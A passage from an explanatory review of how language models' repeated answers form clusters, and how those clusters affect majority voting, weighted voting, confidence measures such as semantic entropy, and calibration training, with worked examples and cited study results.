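The researchers conclude that the models chose the wrong quantities. The result is evidence against arithmetic slips as the main cause of these errors, but the instruction also changed how the models estimated. A product of several bad guesses can be much further from the truth than one overall guess, so the experiment can't show how much of the original error came from arithmetic.

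### When several causes combine

A remembered value can also enter in the middle of a calculation. Suppose a response correctly splits 47 × 86 into 47 × 80 and 47 × 6 but recalls 47 × 6 as 292 instead of 282. Its answer is 3,760 + 292 = 4,052, which is 10 too high. The error looks like a carrying mistake, but it comes from a misremembered product.

The mixture formula can include both causes. If s is the strategy and v is the intermediate value:

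p(a | q) = Σ p(s | q) × p(v | q, s) × p(a | q, s, v), summed over all values of s and v

If 80% of responses split the product this way, and half of those use 292, then 40% of all responses answer 4,052. An instruction to multiply exactly would enlarge this wrong cluster to 50% if it made every response split the product this way.

Changing the second number can help find the source of such an error. Calculating 47 × 96 also involves 47 × 6, so the same wrong value, 292, would give 4,522 instead of 4,512. Calculating 47 × 87 doesn't involve it, so the error should disappear. The researcher could also ask for 47 × 6 separately. These tests wouldn't show whether the model had memorized 292 or miscalculated it the same way each time, because a wrong carry in 47 × 6 also gives 292.

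*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) examines how memory produces wrong tokens in a model's written reasoning. It divides these tokens among three kinds of memorized pattern. For OLMo 7B Instruct, an open model, short-range patterns were the main influence on 57% of the wrong tokens in ordinary applied mathematics problems and 42% in rarer ones. Because the shares for the three kinds add up to 100%, they compare the kinds with each other and don't measure how much memory contributes compared with strategy or calculation.

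The shift-cipher study gives a clearer case of combined causes. To decode a letter with a shift of 20, a model can move back 20 places or forward 6, since the alphabet has 26 letters. A plot of the individual letters that GPT-4 wrote in its working had two peaks. One was at the correct shift, and the other was at the shift produced by moving the number of places from one method in the direction of the other. For the coded letter U, the correct result is A, but moving back 6 places gives O. Because these wrong answers came from mixing two valid methods, classifying them only as calculation errors or only as a faulty strategy would be misleading.

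### Studies that run several tests together

The same study, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, comes closest to testing several explanations on one set of questions. In a single statistical model of GPT-4's successes and failures, the size of the shift, how often that shift appears online and the probability of the decoded word each had a clear effect.

The researchers also compared the written steps with the final answers. If the steps gave S, T, A and Z, GPT-4 might still answer "STAY" because it is more probable than "STAZ". With a shift of 4, the model gave the correct answer despite wrong steps for 34 of 100 probable words and 1 of 100 improbable ones. With the common shift of 13, these figures rose to 55 and 19. The final answers therefore seem to depend on the written steps, the word's probability and memory of the cipher at the same time.

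But the researchers collected only one response to each problem. The two peaks come from pooling letters across many words, so they don't show that repeated answers to one word would form separate clusters. The experiments by Bolton and colleagues and Goudarzi and colleagues have the same limitation.

No researchers appear to have combined several of the five tests on repeated answers to the same questions. For 47 × 86, a basic version would need five prompts: the original question, the same question with 87 in place of 86, an instruction to multiply exactly, an instruction to round, and a neutral instruction of similar length. Fifty responses to each would take 250 calls to the model. That is enough to see a cluster containing 40% of the answers move or disappear, but each measured share near 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

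## What answer clusters do to majority voting

Majority voting samples several responses to a question and returns the most frequent answer, even if it gets less than half of the votes. For 47 × 86, 60% of the answers are the correct product, 4,042, so the vote settles on it as more responses are added, but the average of the responses stays wrong. In the AIME problem about binomial coefficients, the vote returns 0, although two of the 16 responses gave the correct answer, 39.

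With enough independent responses, the most frequent answer is almost certain to be the model's most probable answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that voting accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most probable answer is correct. The accuracy of a single response doesn't determine that share, because the share also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

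### Two questions with the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers two questions correctly 40% of the time. On one, its wrong answers are spread evenly over six values, with 10% each. On the other, a single wrong answer has 45%, and the remaining 15% is scattered over many values. If ties are broken at random, the chance that the vote is correct is:

| Responses | Six wrong answers with 10% each | One wrong answer with 45% |
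|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 76% | 43% |
| 50 | over 99% | 35% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 29% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 4% |

In either case, the correct answer wins if it gets more responses than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer with 20% of the responses can win if the other responses all differ from one another.

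On the question with the 45% cluster, voting over a few responses helps slightly, because the scattered answers rarely get enough votes to win. As the number of responses grows, the wrong answer's lead of 5 percentage points gradually decides the result. Voting would therefore appear to help in a test with five or ten responses, even though a large vote almost always picks the wrong answer.

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, describe this with a quantity they call deceptiveness, δ. It compares the leading wrong answer with the correct one and ignores everything else:

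δ = P(leading wrong answer) / [P(leading wrong answer) + P(correct answer)]

As the number of votes grows, the accuracy of the majority answer provably approaches 100% if δ is below 0.5 and 0% if δ is above 0.5. δ is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 on one question and 0.45/0.85 = 0.53 on the other.

The gap between the top two answers also determines how many responses the vote needs. According to *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), n votes return the most probable answer with a probability of at least:

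1 − (m − 1) × e^(−nγ²/2)

Here m is the number of possible answers and γ is the gap. For the question with six wrong answers, γ is 0.3 and m is 7, so a majority vote over 100 responses succeeds at least 93% of the time. Because the formula squares the gap, a gap of 0.05 needs 36 times as many responses as a gap of 0.3 to shrink the exponential term by the same amount.

Researchers who record only whether each response was correct can't tell these two questions apart. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, show that such records generally don't determine voting accuracy or the benefit of more votes. If the records include how often each answer occurred, their method can calculate the exact average accuracy over all smaller votes drawn from the stored responses. Voting can also change how models rank. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*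 (2026) describes a model that was less accurate than another on single responses but more accurate after voting.

### Why average accuracy can rise and then fall

A benchmark usually mixes questions on which voting helps with questions on which it hurts. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that average accuracy can then rise and later fall as the number of votes grows. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model is right 85% of the time on 40% of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. One response is right 61% of the time on average, and a vote of five is right 63% of the time. With more votes, accuracy eventually falls towards 40%, because the model's most common answer is correct only on the easier questions.

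*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) treats shared errors as reducing the effective number of votes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two responses, n responses count as only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so eight responses with ρ = 0.3 count as about 2.6. This correlation arises across a set of questions because responses tend to fail on the same ones. On a single question with a fixed prompt, separate calls are still independent draws, so the formula can't predict which answer will win.

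### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often

Althoubi tested whether reasoning before answering affects how wrong answers are distributed. He compared responses with and without reasoning from the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which can answer either way using the same weights. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, because the two usually also differ in training and size. He also tested four other models, making eight settings in total, with each Qwen3 mode counted separately. He collected eight responses per problem in each setting, or 74,944 responses to 1,171 problems from five benchmarks.

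His collision index is the probability that two different wrong responses to a problem, picked at random, give the same answer:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong responses, nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a, and the sum runs over the distinct wrong answers. Of the 14 wrong responses to the AIME problem about binomial coefficients, six gave 0, five gave 501, and three gave other values. The index is (6 × 5 + 5 × 4)/(14 × 13) = 0.27.

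Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons. It also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the responses were correct, which Althoubi calls the danger zone:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 model | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Danger zone, reasoning off | Danger zone, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
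| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

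MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open answers. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro contains questions on many subjects with ten options each.

The index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect, ten independent comparisons would all show a rise only about 0.1% of the time. These comparisons aren't fully independent, however, because they involve only two models. Four of the ten individual differences could also be due to chance, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single comparison.

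The index could also have risen because the two modes were compared on different problems. It can only be computed for problems with at least two wrong responses, and with reasoning on, the models made so few mistakes that mostly hard problems qualified. On MATH-500, the smaller model had 25 qualifying problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that qualified in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124, so the difference in problems explains little of the effect.

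A fixed preference for certain option letters can't explain the result either, since the weights and the options were the same in both modes. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. Reasoning may lead more responses to use the same faulty method, or it may remove scattered mistakes and leave the recurring ones.

### Why the effects on voting roughly cancel

A higher collision index makes it harder for a correct minority to win the vote. On problems where some but fewer than half of the responses were correct, the smaller Qwen3 model's vote was right 6.7% of the time with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. The larger model's vote was right 14.9% and 20.1% of the time, respectively. Few problems were in this group, so these differences are uncertain.

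Reasoning also makes such problems rarer. The danger zone fell from 36.9% of problems to 13.6%, averaged over the ten comparisons. If the vote succeeds five or six percentage points less often on at most 13.6% of problems, overall accuracy falls by less than one point. The actual loss would be smaller still, because the danger zone also includes problems with no correct responses, which no vote could solve.

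Accuracy gains from voting can be misleading when model settings start with different error rates. On MATH-500, going from one response to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average in the four model settings with reasoning and by 3.5 points in the four without it. But the settings with reasoning had far fewer errors to correct, and voting removed almost the same share of errors in both groups, 25.0% with reasoning and 24.9% without it. On the other four benchmarks together, voting removed a larger share of errors with reasoning (16.3%) than without it (9.1%).

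Reasoning can still be a better use of computing power than voting without it. On MATH-500, one response from the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on was right 94.8% of the time and took about 5,300 tokens. A majority vote over eight responses with reasoning off was right 89.4% of the time and would take about 9,600 tokens.

### How voting can hurt most problems but raise the average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected at least 64 responses from each of two small, older models to all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. For each question, he compared the accuracy of one random response with that of a vote of 64:

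| Model | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | Average accuracy, one response | Average accuracy, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

Both results are possible because the losses were mostly small and the gains were often large. If 20% of the responses to a question are correct but a wrong answer leads, a majority vote over many responses can lower accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. If 55% are correct, the vote can raise accuracy by up to 45 points. Suppose 60 questions are of the first kind and 40 are of the second. Average accuracy then rises from 34% to 40%, although voting lowers accuracy on 60 of the 100 questions.

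The percentages of harmed questions show how often a wrong answer leads, but not how much accuracy is lost. A vote that uses all 64 responses is either right or wrong, so a question counts as harmed whenever the vote is wrong and at least one response was right. A fall from 1 correct response in 64 to none therefore counts as much as the largest loss, which was 47 points.

Bahuguna also estimated how much accuracy could be gained by choosing the best number of votes for each question. Making that choice with knowledge of the correct answers could raise accuracy by roughly 10 to 14 points over a single response. A practical rule accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of the first eight responses agreed and otherwise used 64 votes. It was no more accurate than always using 64 votes, but it needed 29% to 37% fewer responses.

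### When the responses agree

The practical rule failed because agreement poorly predicted correctness. When at least 75% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses agreed, the leading answer was right on 52.5% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, only 35 questions reached that level of agreement, and the leading answer was right on 28.6% of them, slightly less often than when fewer than half of the responses agreed.

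Ding found a similar problem in a larger set, of 265,000 responses. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, collecting 50 responses per question in each run. Agreement, the share of responses that gave the most common answer, was only weakly related to whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across combinations of model, prompt and benchmark.

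GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA Diamond. In 77% of its results, at least 80% of the responses agreed, but the leading answer was wrong in 48% of those results. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning, 59% of its results reached this level of agreement, and the leading answer was wrong in 28% of those.

On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every student who ran the question got a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement, so more samples would hardly help on those questions. But the students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, and Ding acknowledges that some questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. When he repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's, but the two models were right equally often.

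A smaller test with three Claude models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, at 94%, but its leading answer was right on 58% of the questions, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement between models from different companies wasn't reliable either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected from their general preferences.

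Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, stopping once the responses reached a consensus reduced the average number of responses from 50 to about 20 without increasing the error rate. Extra responses are unnecessary when they wouldn't change the winning answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### Giving some votes more weight

Weighted voting gives more weight to responses that seem more reliable, such as those whose tokens the model gave higher probabilities. If every correct response counted double, a correct answer with 40% of the responses would beat a wrong one with 45%, by 80 to 45. But the weights have to come from signals available without the answer key.

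Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes with eight model settings and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. None was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and the average improvement was 0.15 percentage points on MATH-500 and 0.6 points on AIME.

With eight responses, weighting the votes changes the result only when the vote is fairly close or the weights differ greatly. If five responses give the same wrong answer and three give the correct one, the correct answer wins only if its responses have, on average, more than 1.67 times the weight of the others. Using more responses might leave more room for weighting, but it would also require a signal that separates right from wrong responses to the same question.

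Bahuguna tested whether the probabilities Qwen2.5-7B gave its answer letters could identify correct responses. Across all questions, very high confidence in the chosen letter was 5.9 percentage points more common among correct responses than among wrong ones. Among responses to the same question, there was no clear difference (−1.4 points, 95% interval −5.0 to +2.2). Even when a response disagreed with the leading answer, its letter was typically hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next option. This kind of signal may help identify easy questions without helping to pick the correct response to a given question.

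Other researchers are more optimistic about weighting votes by confidence. According to Bahuguna, every signal tested in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* did distinguish between responses to the same question. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) also argues that confidence works better for weighting votes than for picking a single response, because a vote can still cancel scattered errors. How much weighting helps therefore seems to depend on the model and the signal, but Althoubi's results give little reason to expect a large benefit.

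### Replacing the winning answer

A method that chooses among existing responses can correct a wrong vote only if one of them is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often this is possible. They gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models and took majority votes over sets of 16 responses. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. The correct answer was therefore present in 43% of the wrong votes (95% interval 32% to 56%), and choosing among the responses could raise accuracy by at most 9.3 percentage points.

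Ma and Zhang then tested methods that can produce new answers. Each method generated eight more responses or programs and replaced the winning answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. The results depended on where the new answers came from:

- **More reasoning by the same model** rarely changed the answer. When the researchers required seven of the eight responses to agree, it never did.
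- **Programs written by the model** corrected 2.81 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.67 when five had to agree. When six had to agree, they corrected 2.59 and introduced none.
- **Reasoning by a more accurate model** corrected up to 9.04 errors per 100 cases. But the combination did not clearly beat the more accurate model on its own, even when that model used only eight responses.

The first result is what we would expect if new responses come from much the same answer distribution as the old ones. Programs change how the answer is calculated, so their success fits the view that some clusters come from calculation errors. But writing a program may also lead the model to set up the problem differently, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Stricter rules also left very few cases to judge. When all eight programs had to agree, they changed the answer on only eight questions.

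*The Majority is not always right* (2025) instead trains a model to read all the responses and write a final solution. This could help when the correct answer is in a smaller cluster, because the model can examine the arguments rather than count answers.

A system can also decline to answer when too few responses agree. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested this with 50 responses per question from Llama 3 70B, an older model, on multiplication problems without written working. Voting didn't improve overall accuracy, but stricter agreement rules raised the share of given answers that were correct from 61% to 88%. Stricter rules also reject votes that would have been correct. In the example with six wrong answers at 10% each, the correct answer has only 40%, so a rule requiring 60% agreement would almost never let the system answer, even though a vote of 100 is practically always right. The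 rule would also accept a self-consistent error, since every response agrees.

### What sampling by strategy would change

Taking more samples of the same kind can't change which answer is most probable, but a researcher can change it by prompting for several methods and pooling the answers, which is called sampling by strategy. Whether this helps depends on why the clusters formed.

If the clusters come from different strategies, ordinary majority voting favors the strategy the model uses most, so strategy-selection bias can give a faulty method the lead. Suppose 70% of responses to the shop problem add the percentages and answer $100. If a researcher instead prompted equally for three methods (applying the changes in turn, multiplying 1.2 by 0.8, and adding the percentages), $96 would get two thirds of the votes. But the first two methods are closely related, and counting them as one would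 produce a tie. The result therefore depends on how the researcher divides the strategies. Equal shares can also make a model less accurate if it already prefers a sound method.

When a model recalls one answer in some responses and computes a different one in others, the result of the vote depends on how often it recalls. In the altered riddle about the three doors, computation is right 90% of the time, so the correct door wins as long as recall accounts for less than about 47% of the responses. Above that share, the lion's door wins. Prompting for different methods helps only if it makes recall less common, so rewording the riddle may be more effective.

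Sampling by strategy seems most promising for approximate calculation. In the six-digit addition with a 20% risk of error at each close carry, 51.2% of the responses give the correct total and 12.8% give each common wrong total, so ordinary voting already works. But if one carry goes wrong about half the time, two totals are almost equally common. Sound methods with different intermediate steps should still produce the same correct total, while their errors should lead to different wrong totals.

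If the clusters reflect the model's uncertainty, new methods add little unless they bring in new information. Suppose a model is well calibrated and splits its answers 60/40 on many questions. A single response is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, and a large vote is right 60% of the time. More votes can't raise that figure. If the format causes the clusters, reordering the options between responses and counting answers by content addresses the problem more directly than changing the strategy does.

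There is little direct evidence on mixing sources of answers, and it is discouraging. *Model Capability Dominates* assigned different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, to different attempts at competition mathematics problems, and reports that this did not work. Experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest that prescribing strategies can also make individual responses less accurate. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) pooled votes from several policies (its term for the systems that generate the responses) on a set of geometry problems. With nine votes on the test set, the difference from voting within the best single policy was between −1.3 and +3.5 percentage points, so a benefit is possible but not established.

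## What answer clusters mean for confidence and calibration

A system that samples several responses can report its answer along with how far the responses agree. If 70% of them give 1948 as the singer's birth year, the system might state its confidence as 70%. This figure only measures how often the model gave that answer, though users will probably take it as the chance that 1948 is right.

### Two ways to read confidence from samples

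The simplest measure of confidence is the share of the largest cluster. The other common measure is semantic entropy, which uses the shares of all the answer classes:

SE = −Σ p_k × ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of answer class k. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The entropy is zero if every response gives the same answer, and ln n if the responses are spread evenly over n answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) converts the entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1 by calculating e^(−SE), which is 1/n for n equally common answers.

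| Shares of the answers | Semantic entropy | e^(−SE) | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.77, 0.115 and 0.115 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| The 16 AIME responses (6, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1) | 1.51 | 0.22 | 0.375 |

The first two distributions have almost the same entropy, but in the first, two answers tie for most common, while in the second, the most common answer is nearly seven times as common as either of the others.

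The share of responses in the largest cluster doesn't show how the rest are distributed. It is 50% when two answers split the responses evenly, and also when one answer has half of them and fifty others have 1% each. A majority vote is a coin toss in the first case but reliably picks the leading answer in the second. Entropy distinguishes the two cases, at 0.69 nats for the first and 2.65 nats for the second.

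Neither measure depends on what the answers are. An even split between 1,000 and 1,020 seats has the same entropy as one between 1,000 and 2,000. Both measures are also the same whether the correct answer is in the larger or the smaller cluster.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Researchers usually test confidence in two ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. To compute it, researchers group the questions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

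A system needs both a low calibration error and a high AUROC. If it reports 60% confidence on every question and is right on 60% of them, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

Wang and colleagues measured calibration for five commercial models on three sets of open questions, with 50 responses per question. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage in each response. The table shows the results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The calibration errors are in percentage points.

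| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | Error, cluster share | Error, stated confidence | HLE accuracy | Error, cluster share | Error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 18 | 52 | 10.1% | 45 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 35 | 20 | 20.5% | 44 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 17 | 38 | 15.1% | 52 | 79 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 35 | 61 | 6.9% | 58 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 51 | 60 | 5.3% | 67 | 81 |

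The cluster share was better calibrated than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, but its errors were still large. When Wang and colleagues used all 50 responses both to choose Claude's leading answer and to measure its share, the average share on SimpleQA was 83.5%, but accuracy was only 48.2%. The gap of 35.3 points equals the calibration error for the same shares. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in the average gap but not in the calibration error, so the two can be equal only if the model was overconfident at practically every level of cluster share.

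### What a share means under each explanation

A cluster's share can be the probability that its answer is right, or only the frequency of something that happens while the model responds:

- **Different strategies.** The share measures how often the model uses a method. In the shop example, 70% of the responses apply the two changes in turn and reach $96. That answer is certainly right, so 70% is not its probability of being right.
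- **A remembered answer.** The share depends on how often the model recalls. With recall in 40% of the responses, the correct door gets 54% on the altered riddle and 94% on the original, although the model is equally good at working out the answer in both cases.
- **Approximate calculation.** The share of the correct answer is the chance of finishing without a slip. In the six-digit addition, the correct total has only 51.2% of the responses, but a large vote is almost certain to be right, so a confidence of 51% is much too low.
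- **Uncertainty.** The share is meant to be the probability itself.
- **Format or analysis.** Part of the share reflects the appeal of an option or the researcher's grouping, so it can change when the options change order.

Training on prediction can make the largest cluster's share of answers match accuracy, whatever formed the clusters, but only on average over a set of questions. The share can still differ from accuracy for each type of question in the set, as with the geography and sports questions.

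When clusters have different causes, confidence can match accuracy overall but be wrong for each type of question. Suppose the leading answer to every question has 60% of the responses, and that share is used as the confidence. Half the questions are long calculations, where slips lead to many different wrong answers and the leading answer is right 95% of the time. The other half are altered riddles, where the leading answer is often the answer to the original riddle and is right only 25% of the time. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the calibration error is zero, but the confidence is 35 points too low on the calculations and 35 points too high on the riddles.

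No correction based only on the share can fix this, because the same 60% would have to become both 95% and 25%. A correction would have to use the type of question, which is often easy to recognize, and would need test questions of each type with known correct answers. With 100 test questions of one type and an accuracy near 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

### Errors that every response repeats

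A self-consistent error leaves no disagreement to measure. *Too Consistent to Detect* tests how well several methods detect such errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. For each model, the researchers built one test with only self-consistent errors and another with the same number of other errors, along with equal numbers of correct answers. They took the 15 extra samples at temperature 0.5, so the answers behind some self-consistent errors might have varied at a higher temperature.

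For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on the others. The table gives the range over all four models and both sets of questions:

| Detection method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
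| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, combined with a probe of a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition. If all the responses agree, their entropy is zero, so no correct answer can have lower entropy. If the entropy is calculated from those same responses, the score can be at most 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only if the responses are also unanimous for every correct answer. The few scores above 0.5 suggest that the researchers calculated the entropy from different samples or groupings.

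The results for the other methods are more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee that those methods will fail. Even the probes, which are trained on answers marked right or wrong, did worse on self-consistent errors. These errors largely resemble correct answers, both inside the model and in its responses.

Larger models don't seem to avoid self-consistent errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the number of these errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. Unanimous wrong answers therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

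A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the open questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding found much more overlap between two models on four-option questions, which have only three wrong answers. Some of the benefit may also come from using a better model. In one comparison, a probe of Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874 on the smaller Qwen model's answers, and combining it with the original probe raised this only to 0.879.

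### Can a model describe its own answer distribution?

A system could state the possible answers and how likely each one is, instead of giving a single confidence number. To do this without repeated sampling, the model would have to describe its own answer distribution. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this.

SelfReflect measures how well a description captures the information in a model's sampled answers. A judge model predicts a missing word in a new answer from the tested model, once with the description as context and once with 50 sampled answers. If the description contains the same information as the samples, the two predictions should match, so a smaller difference between them means a better description. In a check with known good descriptions, SelfReflect rated them better than slightly incomplete ones 94% of the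 time.

The researchers tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of three factual question sets. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 1,000, for four of the models. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Most probable answer alone | Asked to summarize the possible answers | The same, with a chain of thought | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 99 | 101 | 90 |
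| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

For these models, asking for all the possibilities gave a worse description than just stating the most probable answer. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. Summaries of sampled answers were better, and those for Qwen2.5 72B scored 88, close to the 90 for summaries people wrote from the same kind of samples. All of these models are now old.

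The main problem was that summaries listed alternatives the model hardly ever gives. On 36% of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B's chain-of-thought summary named several answers although the sampled answers agreed. Giving only the most probable answer instead hid the others on the 46% of questions where the samples contained several answers. These results suggest that a model writing "it could also be Toulouse" is weak evidence that Toulouse forms a cluster.

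A summary can faithfully describe the distribution of a model's answers even when those answers are wrong. Still, summaries of sampled answers included the correct answer on 76.0% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 71.3% for the most probable answer alone.

### Training a model to list alternatives

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes a way to train models for this task. Qwen3-8B had to give three different answers in one response, each with a confidence q. The reward was:

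(number of correct answers) − (average of (q − c)² over the three answers)

Here c is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. If only tuberculosis were correct, the reward would be 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.82.

Suppose a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being correct, and the penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). The expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p.

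The researchers compared this model with one trained to give a single answer and a confidence, which they sampled three times. On a medical task where several diagnoses can be correct, this model scored 0.77 on the measure of correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.65 for the single-answer model, and its average length was 510 tokens rather than 1,378. But its first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Both models' confidence in their leading diagnosis was well calibrated, with errors of 1 and 2 percentage points.

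Calibration was much worse on HotpotQA questions from which the researchers had removed some of the necessary text. The calibration error for the first answer was 31 points, compared with 13 for single-answer training. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, which implies that one of the answers must be right, but the correct answer was among the three only 27% of the time.

The reward compares these confidences with whether the answers are correct, not with how often the model would give answers from each cluster in separate calls. A model could therefore learn to give useful confidences without being able to describe its own answer distribution.

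### Training the answer distribution itself

Yu and colleagues instead train the model so that agreement becomes a better sign of correctness. For each question, the model generates eight responses. A correct response earns 1 point. Every response also gets a second reward based on the share s of the other seven that agree with it. This reward is s for a correct response and 1 − s for a wrong one, multiplied by a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

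Suppose three responses are correct and the other five share one wrong answer. With a weight of 1, each correct response gets 1 + 2/7 = 1.29 points and each wrong one gets 1 − 4/7 = 0.43. If the five wrong answers were all different, each would get 1 point. The training therefore gathers correct responses into one cluster and breaks up clusters of wrong ones.

The researchers trained three older models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on that set and three others, using 16 responses per question and e^(−SE) as the confidence. The table gives averages over the four sets, with calibration errors in percentage points:

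| Model | Calibration error, original | Error, rewarded for correctness only | Error, both rewards | AUROC, original | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 18.6 | 10.8 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9 | 25.8 | 11.1 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 20.6 | 13.0 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

Average accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the accuracy reached by training on correctness alone. With only the agreement reward, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples, because a model can also earn that reward by giving wrong answers that all differ.

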